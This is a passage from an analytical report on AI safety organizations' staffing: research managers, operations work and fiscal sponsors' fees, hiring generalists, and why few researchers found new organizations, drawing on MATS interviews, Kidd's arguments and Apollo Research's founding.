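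Antes, Kuykendall and DuBois (2019), in *The lab management practices of “Research Exemplars” that foster research rigor*, interviewed 52 heads of laboratories whom others had nominated for excellent and honest research. Their accounts can help a new manager, but the study had no comparison group of ordinary laboratories, so nobody can tell which of their habits made the difference. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2016) used a more promising design for this question, surveying biology laboratories in Japanese universities about how the head and the other members divided planning, experiments and writing, and comparing the answers with how much each laboratory produced. A similar survey of AI safety groups could help show which of a research lead's tasks other people can take on.

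### Why researchers become managers by default

In a small organization, the person who started a project usually understands it best, so new researchers go to that person for help. The person can become their manager without anyone formally deciding it. Hiring a manager from outside costs money and takes months, and 80,000 Hours says that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. One of the practitioners interviewed in 2026 said that some researchers become managers out of a sense of duty.

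Promotion is also a reward, and Benson and colleagues suggest that firms may knowingly accept worse managers because the prospect of promotion makes everyone else work harder. Firms that paid larger bonuses and commissions relied less on sales figures when choosing managers. Microsoft and IBM have long had separate career ladders, which allow engineers to advance without managing anyone. A research organization of ten people has few levels on either ladder, but it can pay an excellent researcher more without giving them a team.

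The obvious downside of making a researcher a manager is that they do less research of their own. For example, a researcher might give up 15 of 40 working hours a week to supervise five colleagues. If all six are equally productive, the organization breaks even when the supervision helps each colleague get 7.5 percent more done. If the new manager was twice as productive as the others, each colleague has to get 15 percent more done.

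MATS participants estimated that research managers increased their output by 18 percent on average, though they could only guess how they would have done without one. In the study by Lazear and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst bosses was about 13 percent of a worker's output. Differences of that size could determine whether turning a strong researcher into a manager is worthwhile.

New managers also tend to learn by trial and error. MIT Professional Education's *Values-Based Leadership* reports that in a survey by the journal *Nature*, two-thirds of laboratory heads said they had received no training in the past year in managing people or running a laboratory. In CAI's *Study*, a radio station's report on the survey, a *Nature* editor says that among those who had received some, five found it useful for every one who did not. These self-reports do not show whether their staff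 noticed any improvement.

A researcher can try the job before taking it on permanently. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a 2026 article by someone who had managed six research groups in a training program, recommends spending about three months as a research manager on a fellowship. The researcher would see five groups at work, each with its own mentor, and could then return to research. The author admits the case is one-sided, and lists the drawbacks as a stalled research agenda, lost momentum on existing projects and the emotional strain of managing people. A trial also reduces the employer's risk of permanently moving a good researcher into a management job they do poorly.

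## What do operations staff do, and can outside professionals fill the posts?

Suppose a researcher and two colleagues want to start an AI safety organization in the United States, and a foundation offers them $600,000 for the first year. None of them has run a payroll. Before they can do much research, they have to decide where the money goes, who employs them and who signs the contracts.

### The first year

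Founders of a new organization may at first be unable to accept a grant. Some private foundations give only to public charities, according to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. A founder who puts the money in a personal bank account may owe income tax on it.

They could register their own charity. In the United States, this means setting up a nonprofit corporation in a state and applying to the federal tax authority for tax-exempt status. *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* is a guide to the alternatives, written by a member of the sponsorship team at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that also hosts other groups' projects. Commenters on the guide point out that groups expecting no more than $50,000 can use a short application form, and that approval counts from the date of founding if the group applies within 27 months.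 These founders have too much money to use the short form. They also need a board. Even with only three people, a board is useful if two of them fall out or a funder asks who oversees the budget.

Alternatively, the founders could join a fiscal sponsor, and their organization would legally become one of the sponsor's projects. The sponsor receives the grant, employs the staff, applies for their visas and usually handles bookkeeping, payroll and tax filings. It also has final control of the money, so the founders may have to follow its rules on spending, hiring and travel. Sponsors tend to be cautious, because a lawsuit over one project could harm all their others. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises founders to compare how much control sponsors keep, since some oversee projects more closely than others.

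A US charity cannot support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying, whether or not it has a sponsor. These rules restrict a policy group more than a technical one.

Many of the early tasks depend on one another. The organization can't have its own bank account without a legal entity or a sponsor, and it can't pay anyone without an account. A researcher from abroad can't get a work visa through the organization until there is a legal entity to employ them. Founders who leave the paperwork until the grant arrives may wait months for their first hire.

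Other mistakes cause trouble later. *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* warns about the tax, payroll and contract problems in this table. The other rows are hypothetical examples.

| Task | What can happen if the founders neglect it |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and tax | They file incorrect returns, pay fines and risk losing tax-exempt status |
| Payroll | They treat an employee as a contractor, then owe back pay and a fine |
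| Contracts | They promise a supplier or customer something they cannot afford or deliver |
| Visas | A researcher accepts a job and cannot start it |
| Computing and office space | They pay for a year of computing power, then change the experiments and no longer need it |
| Hiring | They lose weeks to interviews, and good candidates take other jobs |
| Reporting to funders | They can't say how much of each grant is left when it is time to ask for more |

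Founders usually do all this themselves at first. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn thinks operations matter little while a handful of people try out an idea for six months, but good operations staff make a huge difference once the group commits to staying together. Founders often get help next from a sponsor or a part-time accountant. The first operations employee is likely to be a generalist who coordinates this outside help and runs hiring. Separate posts for recruitment, programs and finance make sense later, when each is a full week's work.

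A founder may make the mistake of hiring another researcher before operations staff, because an unfinished experiment is more visible than a missing budget. The founder then has one more person to coordinate and even less time for research.

### Buying the work in

*How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* describes an organization that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, about one full-time job. The work is split equally among legal compliance, finance, personnel and recruitment. The organization could hire one employee for all of it or pay four specialists for 500 hours each. The guide favors specialists because few people know all four subjects well, and those who do are expensive.

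The guide's rough guess is also that specialists would need 5 to 15 percent fewer hours. They would then save money only if they charged no more than about 5 to 18 percent above an employee's hourly cost. Outside specialists may well charge more than that, so their making fewer costly mistakes is a better reason to use them. Someone inside the organization also has to brief four people instead of one. The guide's author discloses working for a team that sells these services.

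In 2023, Hobbhahn directed founders to Rethink Priorities, Effective Ventures and Charity Entrepreneurship for fiscal sponsorship. By March 2026, *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a web page for people starting AI safety organizations, listed seven sponsors, of which only Rethink Priorities was on Hobbhahn's list. In *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) say they built the page largely because Ryan Kidd of MATS kept sending founders the same links.

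The services suit different clients. Ashgro's examples of suitable clients are an independent technical researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy organization. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also works with university research groups, and reports supporting more than 150 groups and projects since 2017. It can buy equipment and software for a university group or hire experts to support the group's research. According to Anti Entropy's *Announcing SparkWell*, SparkWell houses projects for six, 12 or 24 months and prepares them to become independent.

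Impact Ops is an agency rather than a sponsor, so its clients need their own legal entity or help setting one up. Its *Lessons learned from two years* reports work for more than 50 organizations, including more than 80 hiring rounds and at least 15 projects that needed a new legal entity or the systems to run one. By June 2026, Impact Ops was supporting about 40 organizations, according to Wandia Musyimi, who advertised its vacancies. Many of these organizations work on AI safety, and others on global health, animal welfare or climate.

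The table compares some of these services with Educopia, a sponsor from outside the field. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* and Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* give each organization's terms.

| Provider | What it covers | What it charges |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Accounting, legal and tax compliance, expenses, personnel administration | 5–10% of a project's income |
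| Convergence Analysis | Holding grants, paying staff, tax filings, bookkeeping | About 7% of spending, for projects that spend at least $100,000 a year |
| SparkWell | Tax-exempt status, bookkeeping, compliance, mentoring | 7% of money raised or received |
| Impact Ops | Finance, recruitment, legal set-up, checks on donors, reviews of operations, databases and other systems | Client fees |
| Educopia | Holding grants, accounting, compliance | 15% of income for full sponsorship of projects joining after June 2026 |

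For the three founders with $600,000, a 7 percent fee would be $42,000. Ashgro would charge them $30,000 to $60,000, and Educopia would charge $90,000. Impact Ops earned just over $1 million in its first two years, or roughly $20,000 per client, though some clients had only recently joined.

A sponsor's percentage fee becomes less attractive as an organization grows. For the imagined organization of 20, with a budget of $6.3 million, a 7 percent fee would be $441,000, which is more than it spends on an average employee. One finance and personnel specialist does most of the same work there. A sponsor may lower its rate for a project of that size, but at some point leaving the sponsor becomes cheaper than staying.

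Shared services have limited capacity too. According to *Rethink Priorities*, a profile on the data site Impala, the nonprofit's sponsorship program received 71 expressions of interest after July 2022 and supported 12 projects. Some of the others may have been unsuitable or found another sponsor. Convergence Analysis tells applicants that a refusal is often due to its own limited capacity, and Anti Entropy wants evidence that a project's funding is secure or very likely. Convergence Analysis also leaves fundraising, recruitment and management to the team it hosts.

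### What employers said in 2026

In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety contacted about 20 organizations to ask how they hire generalists. Twelve replied, and the pair analyzed seven interviews and one set of written answers. These probably came from seven people, since one interview was a second conversation with someone they had already interviewed. The respondents were senior staff, including people in charge of operations, finance and hiring, and most worked in field-building or governance. The interviewers acknowledged that they had not spoken to enough technical organizations.

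Both interviewers had struggled to enter the field, and they began with the idea that it needed a fellowship for generalists. They disclosed this, tried to keep solutions out of the conversations and asked readers for contrary evidence. They used AI to suggest themes in the transcripts and checked the results by hand. With so few responses, the study can show what some employers think, but not how common each view is.

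Its clearest finding was that employers rely on personal connections. Four participants said this was their most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds often drew few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. Applicants can also use AI to write polished answers, so employers learn less from a written application.

A referral can fill a post quickly, but the employer never finds out who else could have done the job. Employers would therefore rely heavily on referrals if good candidates were scarce, but also if there were many good candidates they did not know.

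The leader of a small, established research organization said that finding generalists was not one of its main problems. A referral had solved its most recent difficulty in operations. The interviewers thought the field could still have a shortage that some organizations avoid through good networks. The shortage may also be brief and local, so that an employer notices it only when someone leaves. A participant who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the jobs they fill each year are close to operations, which shows demand but not how long the posts stay empty.

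#### Commitment or skill

Some participants thought employers should look first for commitment to reducing AI risk, because a new employee can learn about the field but may never come to care about it. Others put professional skill first. They argued that applying for these jobs despite the salaries and uncertain career prospects already shows some commitment, and that screening further for it drives away good candidates.

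The study also found that employers may mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of concern about AI. A hospital administrator who has worried about AI for years may not know the field's vocabulary, and someone who has attended its conferences can sound committed without being so. No participant had systematically tested which kind of hire does better.

They came closest to agreement on work tests, in which a candidate does a sample of the job. In a comment on *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety*, a manager who hires generalists similarly advised candidates to show that they have succeeded at the work itself, which usually isn't public writing about AI. The manager added that success in a generalist job can be hard to demonstrate.

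The participant who had done the most hiring considered nonprofit experience the strongest sign of a good operations candidate. Someone who has run a food bank's finances already knows about restricted grants, charity law and the gaps between grants, all of which someone from a software company may have to learn. This is one person's opinion, but an employer can easily act on it.

#### How quickly outsiders learn the field

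Several participants thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in a few weeks, while professional judgment takes years to develop. They saw plenty of motivated junior people and too few with long experience of management, government or communications. One organization hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions. It reported that this person learned enough in weeks and made the organization much more efficient.

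A reader who had run a small AI safety organization doubted this. He thought that learning the field so fast would take a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who believed otherwise had low standards. He argued that an accountant might be content to remain an accountant, but that an outsider in a more general post will want promotion and may then have to make strategic decisions without understanding why people in the field disagree.

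Both views could be right about different jobs. A few weeks of learning about the field may prepare an outside professional to negotiate with a university or reorganize a budget, but probably not to decide which of two research programs should get the organization's last $200,000.

Putting insiders in charge of operations also has drawbacks. One participant described departments led by people with no operations background, whose work needed correcting. Another had joined a six-year-old organization with no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. An experienced operator could start keeping such records, but unless someone maintains them, the organization will lose that knowledge when the next person leaves.

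### Hobbhahn's reply

Hobbhahn's 2023 article offers a more optimistic explanation of past hiring trouble. He argued that employers had made the job unattractive, sometimes by describing it as everything nobody else wanted to do. He thought good people would apply if employers offered an interesting job. He advised founders to advertise publicly as well as ask around, because many good operations staff don't spend time with researchers.

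Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn founded, has done some of what he recommended. Its chief operating officer says in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* that the sponsorship team at the nonprofit Rethink Priorities helped Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have alone. The testimonial appears in Rethink Priorities' advertisement for the service, but it shows that Apollo outsourced some of its early operations work. Apollo later hired a people and operations manager from outside the AI safety community. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for a 2026 panel discussion, lists her earlier jobs at a consultancy, an online retailer and a Singapore government agency.

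Apollo's success is limited evidence about the whole field. It is one organization with a well-connected founder, and it was hiring for a small team when he wrote. In the 2026 interviews, some employers with the same needs found that open hiring rounds did not work. A better job description can attract more applicants, but junior applicants will still lack ten years of experience.

The posts might attract experienced people from other professions, though, and some seem to be available. A reader who runs a career program at the Centre for Effective Altruism was surprised to hear that senior generalists were scarce. His program had relatively many accomplished professionals who wanted to change careers, and many of them were generalists interested in AI safety. He asked the interviewers to introduce him to employers looking for such people.

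How scarce these people seem also depends on what an employer requires. Suppose 200 people apply to be head of operations, of whom 40 have run operations before and 20 know AI safety well. If the two qualities are unrelated, about four applicants have both. An employer willing to teach AI safety can consider all 40 experienced applicants, though some may not care about the field's aims.

This could explain much of the disagreement. Kairos and Constellation say that hundreds of people apply for non-research jobs but very few qualify, and they include knowledge of AI safety among the basic requirements. Hobbhahn may have been counting people they would reject. Whether Kairos and Constellation should reject them depends on the post.

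### Which posts need knowledge of the field?

Kairos and Constellation ask for knowledge of the field only in soft operations. Their reason, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), is that an outsider would miss valuable opportunities. A program manager might notice, for example, that two workshop participants are working on the same problem and should meet. Going by their account and the interviews, the work might divide like this:

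| Function | How much knowledge of AI safety it needs |
|---|---|
| Payroll, accounts and tax | Almost none, since the rules are the same for other nonprofits |
| Contracts, visas and legal form | Almost none, but the person must know local law |
| Office, travel and equipment | Almost none |
| Buying computing power | Little about AI risk, but some technical knowledge of the experiments |
| Hiring | Little to organize a round, a lot to judge researchers |
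| Reporting to funders | Little for the accounts, more for the research results |
| Fellowships and workshops | A good deal, if the manager chooses participants and topics |
| Head of operations or chief of staff | Some, and more as the person begins to influence strategy |

An organization can share the work of hiring with an outside agency. Impact Ops helped the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a policy organization, with hiring for a senior technology policy specialist, an executive assistant and an operations manager. An agency can write to candidates, organize the tests and keep the process on schedule, but the employer still has to decide whether a candidate for the specialist post understands policy.

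Knowing the organization can matter as much as knowing the field. *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (2026) proposes that organizations give outsiders short paid projects, partly as a cheap way to try them out. A grantmaker who commented on it thought this would suit tasks with a clear end, such as building a website, cleaning up a database or helping with an event. But somebody has to define the task first, and if two managers disagree about its purpose, a permanent employee is better placed than a freelancer to step in.

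A part-time chief financial officer in Australia, who works for several socially minded organizations, said a newcomer could quickly pick up most of the special knowledge the job needed. But clients cared that the officer shared their values, and the work came through existing contacts. An outsider with the right skills may therefore struggle to get a finance job, even one that requires almost no knowledge of AI safety.

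The three founders could avoid some of these difficulties by giving their first operations employee a narrower job. They might hire an experienced nonprofit administrator to handle the budget, the sponsor and the hiring schedule, but choose the workshop topics themselves until the administrator has learned the field.

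## Who can found a research organization, and why do few people do it?

The three founders with $600,000 can pay a sponsor to run their payroll and hire an administrator to keep the schedule. They still have to choose a research direction, persuade a grantmaker that they can pursue it, and recruit people who could earn more elsewhere.

### What the job demands

Founders of AI safety organizations can find it hard to tell whether their work is succeeding. A company that sells accounting software finds out within a year or so whether its customers renew. If the three founders spend that year building a test of whether one AI model can catch another cheating, they may have two papers and a renewed grant but still not know whether the test would catch a dangerous model. Nonprofits have no revenue to show whether their work is succeeding, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for new founders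 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large grantmaker in the field, and even a for-profit company's revenue may not track its effect on AI risk. Coefficient Giving adds that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions, so the founders can't settle the question by asking around.

Founders will get other kinds of feedback, which one commenter on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* thinks comes mostly from funders, AI companies and whatever is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area. If an AI company adopts the founders' test, the test may be good or just easy to pass. Founders who can't tell the difference will tend to drift toward work that pleases these audiences.

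Another commenter argued that the best reason to start an organization is a problem everyone else is neglecting, and that asking people for ideas can't uncover such a problem because they neglect it by not seeing it. Kidd disagreed. He thinks that criticism of a pitch can reveal gaps, and that many funders and founders have long lists of things they want someone to build. One such list appears in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. It includes better ways to detect dangerous AI behavior in everyday use and technology for verifying international AI treaties. A list like this can give founders a topic, but they still have to choose an approach and notice if it is failing.

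Founders also have to win the trust of a very small number of people. Most of the money for AI safety depends on a few advisers who can vet proposals, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving. A software founder, by contrast, can try dozens of other investors after one rejection. Personal contact therefore matters a great deal in AI safety, at least at the start. Kidd, who trained as a quantum physicist, says that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow.

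Coefficient Giving offers new founders $200,000 to $2 million for the first nine to 18 months and, if the idea works, $2 million to $20 million for the next 18 to 36 months. A researcher who leaves a permanent job may have less than a year to show enough progress for the second grant, and progress in AI safety is hard to demonstrate.

Recruitment is another obstacle. In the comments on Kidd's post, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong describes machine learning jobs in industry as among the most prestigious and best paid in the world. Kidd estimates that 22 percent of MATS alumni work on safety at for-profit companies, including startups and the large AI companies. This gives a rough idea of how many of the people a new nonprofit might want are working in business. A nonprofit can try to match a salary, but it has no shares to offer. It can offer more freedom to choose the research, but this will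 only attract good researchers if they believe in the founders' direction.

Few people could do all of this alone, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect them to. It is interested in people with any one of several strengths. Those it lists include research expertise in machine learning, experience building security systems, a record of founding organizations and skill at spotting talented people, but not previous work in AI safety.

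### Kidd's explanations

Kidd gives four main reasons why so few people found research organizations. He declared his conflict of interest, called the post "a lot of hot takes" and credited ChatGPT as a co-author. Testing his reasons properly would require information about people who considered founding an organization and decided against it. He has none, so the most anyone can do is check whether each reason fits what else is known.

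#### Cautious temperaments

Kidd thinks that the people most alert to catastrophic risk tend to be skeptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while founders tend to be none of these. If so, a field that selects people for their concern about AI will end up with fewer founders.

But good founders would be rare in AI safety even if the two traits were unrelated, in the same way that few applicants for head of operations have both experience and knowledge of the field. Kidd's explanation is right only if founders are even rarer than that, and nobody has measured whether they are.

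There are also prominent counterexamples. Habryka asked whether the central examples of founders in AI safety weren't the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd had in mind organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which is reasonable given his subject, but some people who worried about AI were bold enough to start very large companies. Concern about risk may affect what people start more than whether they start anything, and some of the most ambitious have taken the commercial route.

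One commenter, whom Kidd addresses as Cleo, replied that founders in this field should be cautious. An investor in ordinary startups can lose only the money invested, so it makes sense to back many risky ones in the hope that one succeeds enormously, but an AI safety organization that goes wrong could do unlimited harm. Kidd doubts that most such organizations could do enough harm to outweigh their expected benefits, though he makes exceptions for a new company building leading AI models and for a "toxic" advocacy group. He is probably right about groups that publish tests of AI models, but it may not be bad that few reckless people found advocacy groups.

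#### Status and pay

Kidd also argues that being a researcher is the sensible choice for an ambitious person because it brings more status and money and better access to offices and advisers. The MATS mentor whom others in the discussion call Neel thought founding was already "pretty high status", at least for someone who seems to have momentum.

That condition may explain much of the disagreement. People admire a founder with 15 staff and a well-known paper, but they probably didn't admire the same person two years earlier, with no staff and an unanswered grant application. People decide whether to try at that earlier stage, so status that comes only after success gives them little reason to take the risk.

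The problem also seems to depend on the kind of organization. A founder of Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory, agreed that the field's social pressures distort people's motives, including his own, and admitted that he had been keener on new intellectual work than was best for Redwood. But he suspected that Kidd felt the problem more than other executives because working at MATS carries less prestige. A field-builder with a conflict of interest similar to Kidd's said he knew quite a few very competent builders who had been put off. In his experience, people in the field expect those who build organizations to ignore low status out of commitment, but happily accept researchers who are there because the work is interesting.

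Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models, has a similar impression from trying to hire that researchers and philosophers far outnumber entrepreneurs in the AI safety community. All this fits Kidd's explanation, which applies best to training programs, advocacy groups and products, because a person who founds a research organization can usually remain a researcher and get credit as one. Kidd's list of successful founders in research-heavy roles, which includes Beth Barnes of METR and Hobbhahn, suggests that the field rewards combining research with founding.

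Pay is easier to change than status. Coefficient Giving now tells founders that they can pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, and that a worry about pay is usually "a solvable problem". If money was the main obstacle, more researchers should now leave AI companies to start organizations. The offer dates from September 2026, so it is too early to know whether this is happening.

#### Academic origins

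Effective altruism and the rationalist movement did much to popularize AI safety. Kidd says that their founders were largely academics and people who worked on their own in technology, and that both movements came to admire original thinkers more than people who organize others. He complains that 80,000 Hours gives most of its attention to researchers, and that the founders it does interview nearly always do research as well.

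This is plausible as history, but academic science does train people for a good part of a founder's job. The head of a university laboratory chooses the questions, raises the grants, recruits the staff and answers for the results. Kidd himself says that successful founders in AI safety tend to resemble laboratory heads. A new nonprofit has to find the payroll, building and supply of students that a university provides, though its founders can now buy some of these from a sponsor.

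The same movements have also produced many organizations, and Kidd knows of about 150 that promote AI safety. An academic culture may therefore not explain a general lack of founders as well as it explains why founders start many small research groups and fewer product companies or advocacy organizations.

#### Funders wary of growth

Finally, Kidd says that grantmakers have slowed the growth of young organizations, sometimes on purpose, and that an influential 2022 memo opposed building a mass movement because it might dilute the field's quality. People have less reason to found an organization if they expect funders to refuse money for a second year of growth.

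Lack of funding is the easiest explanation to check and the one that recent events have weakened most, at least for the largest grants. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing, 12 days after first speaking with him. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders, supported by paid referrals and a team of talent scouts.

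Kidd may still be right about earlier years despite these grants. Someone who gave up on an idea in 2023 may well have done so because funders seemed reluctant. The grants also don't show that an unknown founder can easily get money, because Irving and Tsimerman already had outstanding reputations. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, and it doesn't expect to answer every application to Project Tailwind. It says a lack of staff time limits its work, but an applicant who hears nothing for months can't tell whether that is the reason or the funder is wary of the proposal.

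In December 2025, a few weeks after Kidd's post, lukeprog reported that funders were receiving no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. Coefficient Giving had therefore begun choosing projects, looking for suitable founders and persuading them to accept the money. Lukeprog was recruiting staff to do more of this and so had reason to stress the need. Even so, funders who go looking for founders are not discouraging those founders from applying, though they may still be discouraging people whose ideas aren't among the projects funders have chosen.

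### Does a founder need long experience in the field?

Neel's main objection to Kidd was that founding an AI safety organization is very hard. He generally recommends it only to people with some experience in the field. A founder constantly has to judge what is best without the mentor a junior researcher can rely on, and often with no clear sign of a mistake. Neel thought most attempts to start new interpretability organizations were doomed. He was happy for newcomers to co-found organizations with experienced people, but struggled to think of a successful one without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

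Kidd replied that people learn to found organizations by doing it, just as they learn research. He pointed out that Neel himself had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first asked him to be a mentor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bad founder can waste several years of a whole team's time, far more than the few months that a few people lose to a bad mentor.

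When questioned, though, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, and limited his argument to training programs, advocacy and products. Another commenter objected even to that, arguing that people who don't understand a field shouldn't be building it.

#### Reluctant founders

The commenter who worried about feedback from funders and AI companies imagined a range of founders, from people who want to lead an army of researchers to researchers who build a team because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. He called the second group "reluctant founders" and preferred people about 70 percent of the way toward that end. He expected those who mainly want to lead to end up working on whatever AI companies and the largest funder already favor. He also doubted that Kidd's proposals, such as more podcast interviews with founders, would attract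 the kind of people he preferred.

Similarly, in Habryka's experience, the founders of the best organizations also wrote a lot and worked out their own understanding of the problem while running them. He added that even this doesn't predict success very well.

The founder of Redwood Research argued that the chief executive of an AI safety organization should spend a lot of time thinking about the research, because research is often the organization's main product and talented people are its main need. The founder compared this to the way the head of a rocket company should know about rockets.

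These are experienced people, and the argument makes sense for research organizations. But most of the evidence is about organizations that survived. If funders mostly back researchers, researchers will run nearly all the successful organizations, even if other founders would have done equally well with the same money. Nobody in the discussion listed the organizations that failed or their founders.

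#### Apollo's founding team

One commenter asked whether Apollo Research had anyone highly experienced when it started. Kidd named Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, who joined shortly afterwards. Another commenter pointed out that Neel had meant experience in AI safety, and could find none in Akin's career history.

According to his website, Hobbhahn worked on a doctorate in machine learning from 2020 to 2023 and was still writing his thesis when he became Apollo's chief executive in May 2023. He had taken part in MATS and, since June 2022, had worked part-time for Epoch, which studies trends in AI. One funder's record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists a $30,103 stipend from July 2022 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside the doctorate. He was 27 when a journalist interviewed him for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* after Apollo's launch.

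Hobbhahn therefore had a serious but short record in AI safety, most of it part-time. His colleagues filled some of the gaps. Lee Sharkey, the chief strategy officer, had done interpretability research at Conjecture, another London organization, and he advised Apollo's interpretability team, which two other people led day to day (*Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, 2023). Akin brought operations experience.

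In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn wrote that the starting team was unusually large, but that he expected this to work because many of its members had worked together before and agreed on a fairly concrete research plan. According to a testimonial on MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page, a core reason it is hard to start an organization is that founders need to know and trust each other. Hobbhahn thought the plan mainly needed more engineers and researchers, not new concepts. This resembles the reluctant founder's situation, where the work is clear but too few people are doing it. The month after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for startup costs, according to its *Apollo Research* page.

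Apollo is evidence against requiring a chief executive to have many years in AI safety. It fits a looser rule that at least one founder should have done the relevant research, and it suggests that a team can combine experience no single member has. But people discuss Apollo because it succeeded, so it can show that a young founder with a short record is able to build a good organization, but not how often such founders do.

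#### The age of founders in business

In defending inexperienced founders, Kidd pointed out that people just out of college start plenty of profitable companies, but successful founders are typically older. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), by the economist Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues, used American government records to find the ages of people who started companies that went on to hire at least one employee. The average founder was about 42. Among the fastest-growing one in 1,000 companies, the average was 45, and the result was similar in high-technology industries. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to build a company that grew that fast. Founders who had previously worked in the same industry also did much better.

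This supports Neel more than Kidd, with some reservations. The economists measured growth, and an AI safety organization can grow quickly while producing useless research. Older founders may do better because they have savings and contacts, which matter less to a 27-year-old who already has a grant and a good network. And the study provides little evidence about experience in AI safety itself, because the field is too new for anyone to have spent 20 years testing advanced language models.

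The result suggests that AI safety organizations may be overlooking people such as 45-year-olds who have run a university laboratory or an engineering department. They have many of the skills that recent graduates lack, but may need a co-founder who knows AI safety. Neel was comfortable with that kind of partnership, and Kidd recommends pairing strong operations people with technical ones.

### How many MATS alumni become founders?

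Kidd himself says in the comments that about 10 percent of MATS alumni "have founded something", which is surprising if researchers really are so reluctant to found organizations. By his account, he encouraged them only by giving a short talk during each program and inviting anyone interested to speak to him.

"Something" could mean a company of 50 people or a side project that lasted a summer. MATS has also described the figure more narrowly, as the share of pre-2025 participants who founded AI safety organizations. Leaving out recent participants is sensible because they have had little time to found anything, but it means the figure does not imply that 10 percent of this year's participants will be founders next year.

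The 10 percent figure also counts people rather than organizations. Ten founders among 100 alumni could have started only about three organizations if they worked in threes, or ten if each found a co-founder outside MATS. At about nine people each, the average size of a technical group in the 2025 count, those organizations would employ roughly 30 to 90 people, including the founders. MATS says that about 80 of every 100 alumni work in AI safety, so we can't tell from the 10 percent figure whether the organizations alumni start employ more people than MATS sends into the field or fewer than half as many. Some of those organizations will also have closed.

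Kidd expects that most of these people were already interested in founding something, and he doesn't claim that MATS turned them into founders. MATS also accepts only a small share of its applicants, many of them unusually ambitious. How far training programs and incubators create founders who would not otherwise have tried is a separate question. But the figure is evidence against the idea that people who train as AI safety researchers hardly ever start anything. Kidd thinks founders tend to select themselves once somebody makes the option clear. If he is right, other fellowships could try giving a short talk, which would take little effort.

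## How good is the evidence that these people are scarce?

Kidd's 10 percent figure for MATS alumni at least comes from counting people. Most of the other evidence about founders, managers and operations staff comes from asking employers what they need, and employers can want more of these people even when candidates aren't scarce.

### What employers told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. It promised them anonymity and published a combined account. MATS mainly wanted to know whom to admit and how to train them, but also to check a claim it had often heard, that a lack of research leadership was what most held AI safety back. It found the claim partly true, mostly for medium-sized organizations.

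The answers depended on the employer's size. Safety teams at AI companies most wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly, and so did organizations with fewer than ten staff. Only organizations with 10 to 30 staff ranked Amplifiers, who manage and communicate, above Iterators, and their need for Amplifiers became strong at around 20 staff. In smaller organizations, the founders usually had these skills themselves. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists only about ten independent technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff, so the finding applies to a small part of the field, although any small group that wants to grow large has to pass through that size.

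An organization that ranks Amplifiers first may still want more Iterators. One of the study's authors recalled that many interviewees asked for about 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The same author estimated that each manager lets an organization take on five to ten Iterators, so an organization can value its next manager very highly and need only one.

MATS also reported that Amplifiers were plentiful outside AI safety, and that organizations often successfully hired people with little previous exposure to it. Yet too few were arriving from other professions, or moving up from technical posts, to meet demand. This suggests that the shortage comes at least as much from a failure to recruit capable people as from a lack of them.

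MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all of them and described the result as "not a quantitative study". MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and most did technical work. Teichman did not report how many interviewees described his main finding, the lack of senior people to supervise juniors.

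The two studies describe different people, although they appear to agree about managers. In 2024, several growing organizations were looking for Amplifiers who could cooperate and compromise, and had noticed that people with strong research vision were often worse at this. That is evidence of a shortage of research managers. In 2025, the scarce people were senior researchers who could choose good questions and mentor others, which is evidence of a shortage of research leads.

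MATS has a stake in some of these conclusions. Teichman found that employers short of supervisors rely on references from trusted colleagues, which makes fellowships like MATS's more valuable for hiring. But his main finding is awkward for a program that trains junior researchers, because it means many of them will struggle to find work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

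### How many applicants are good enough?

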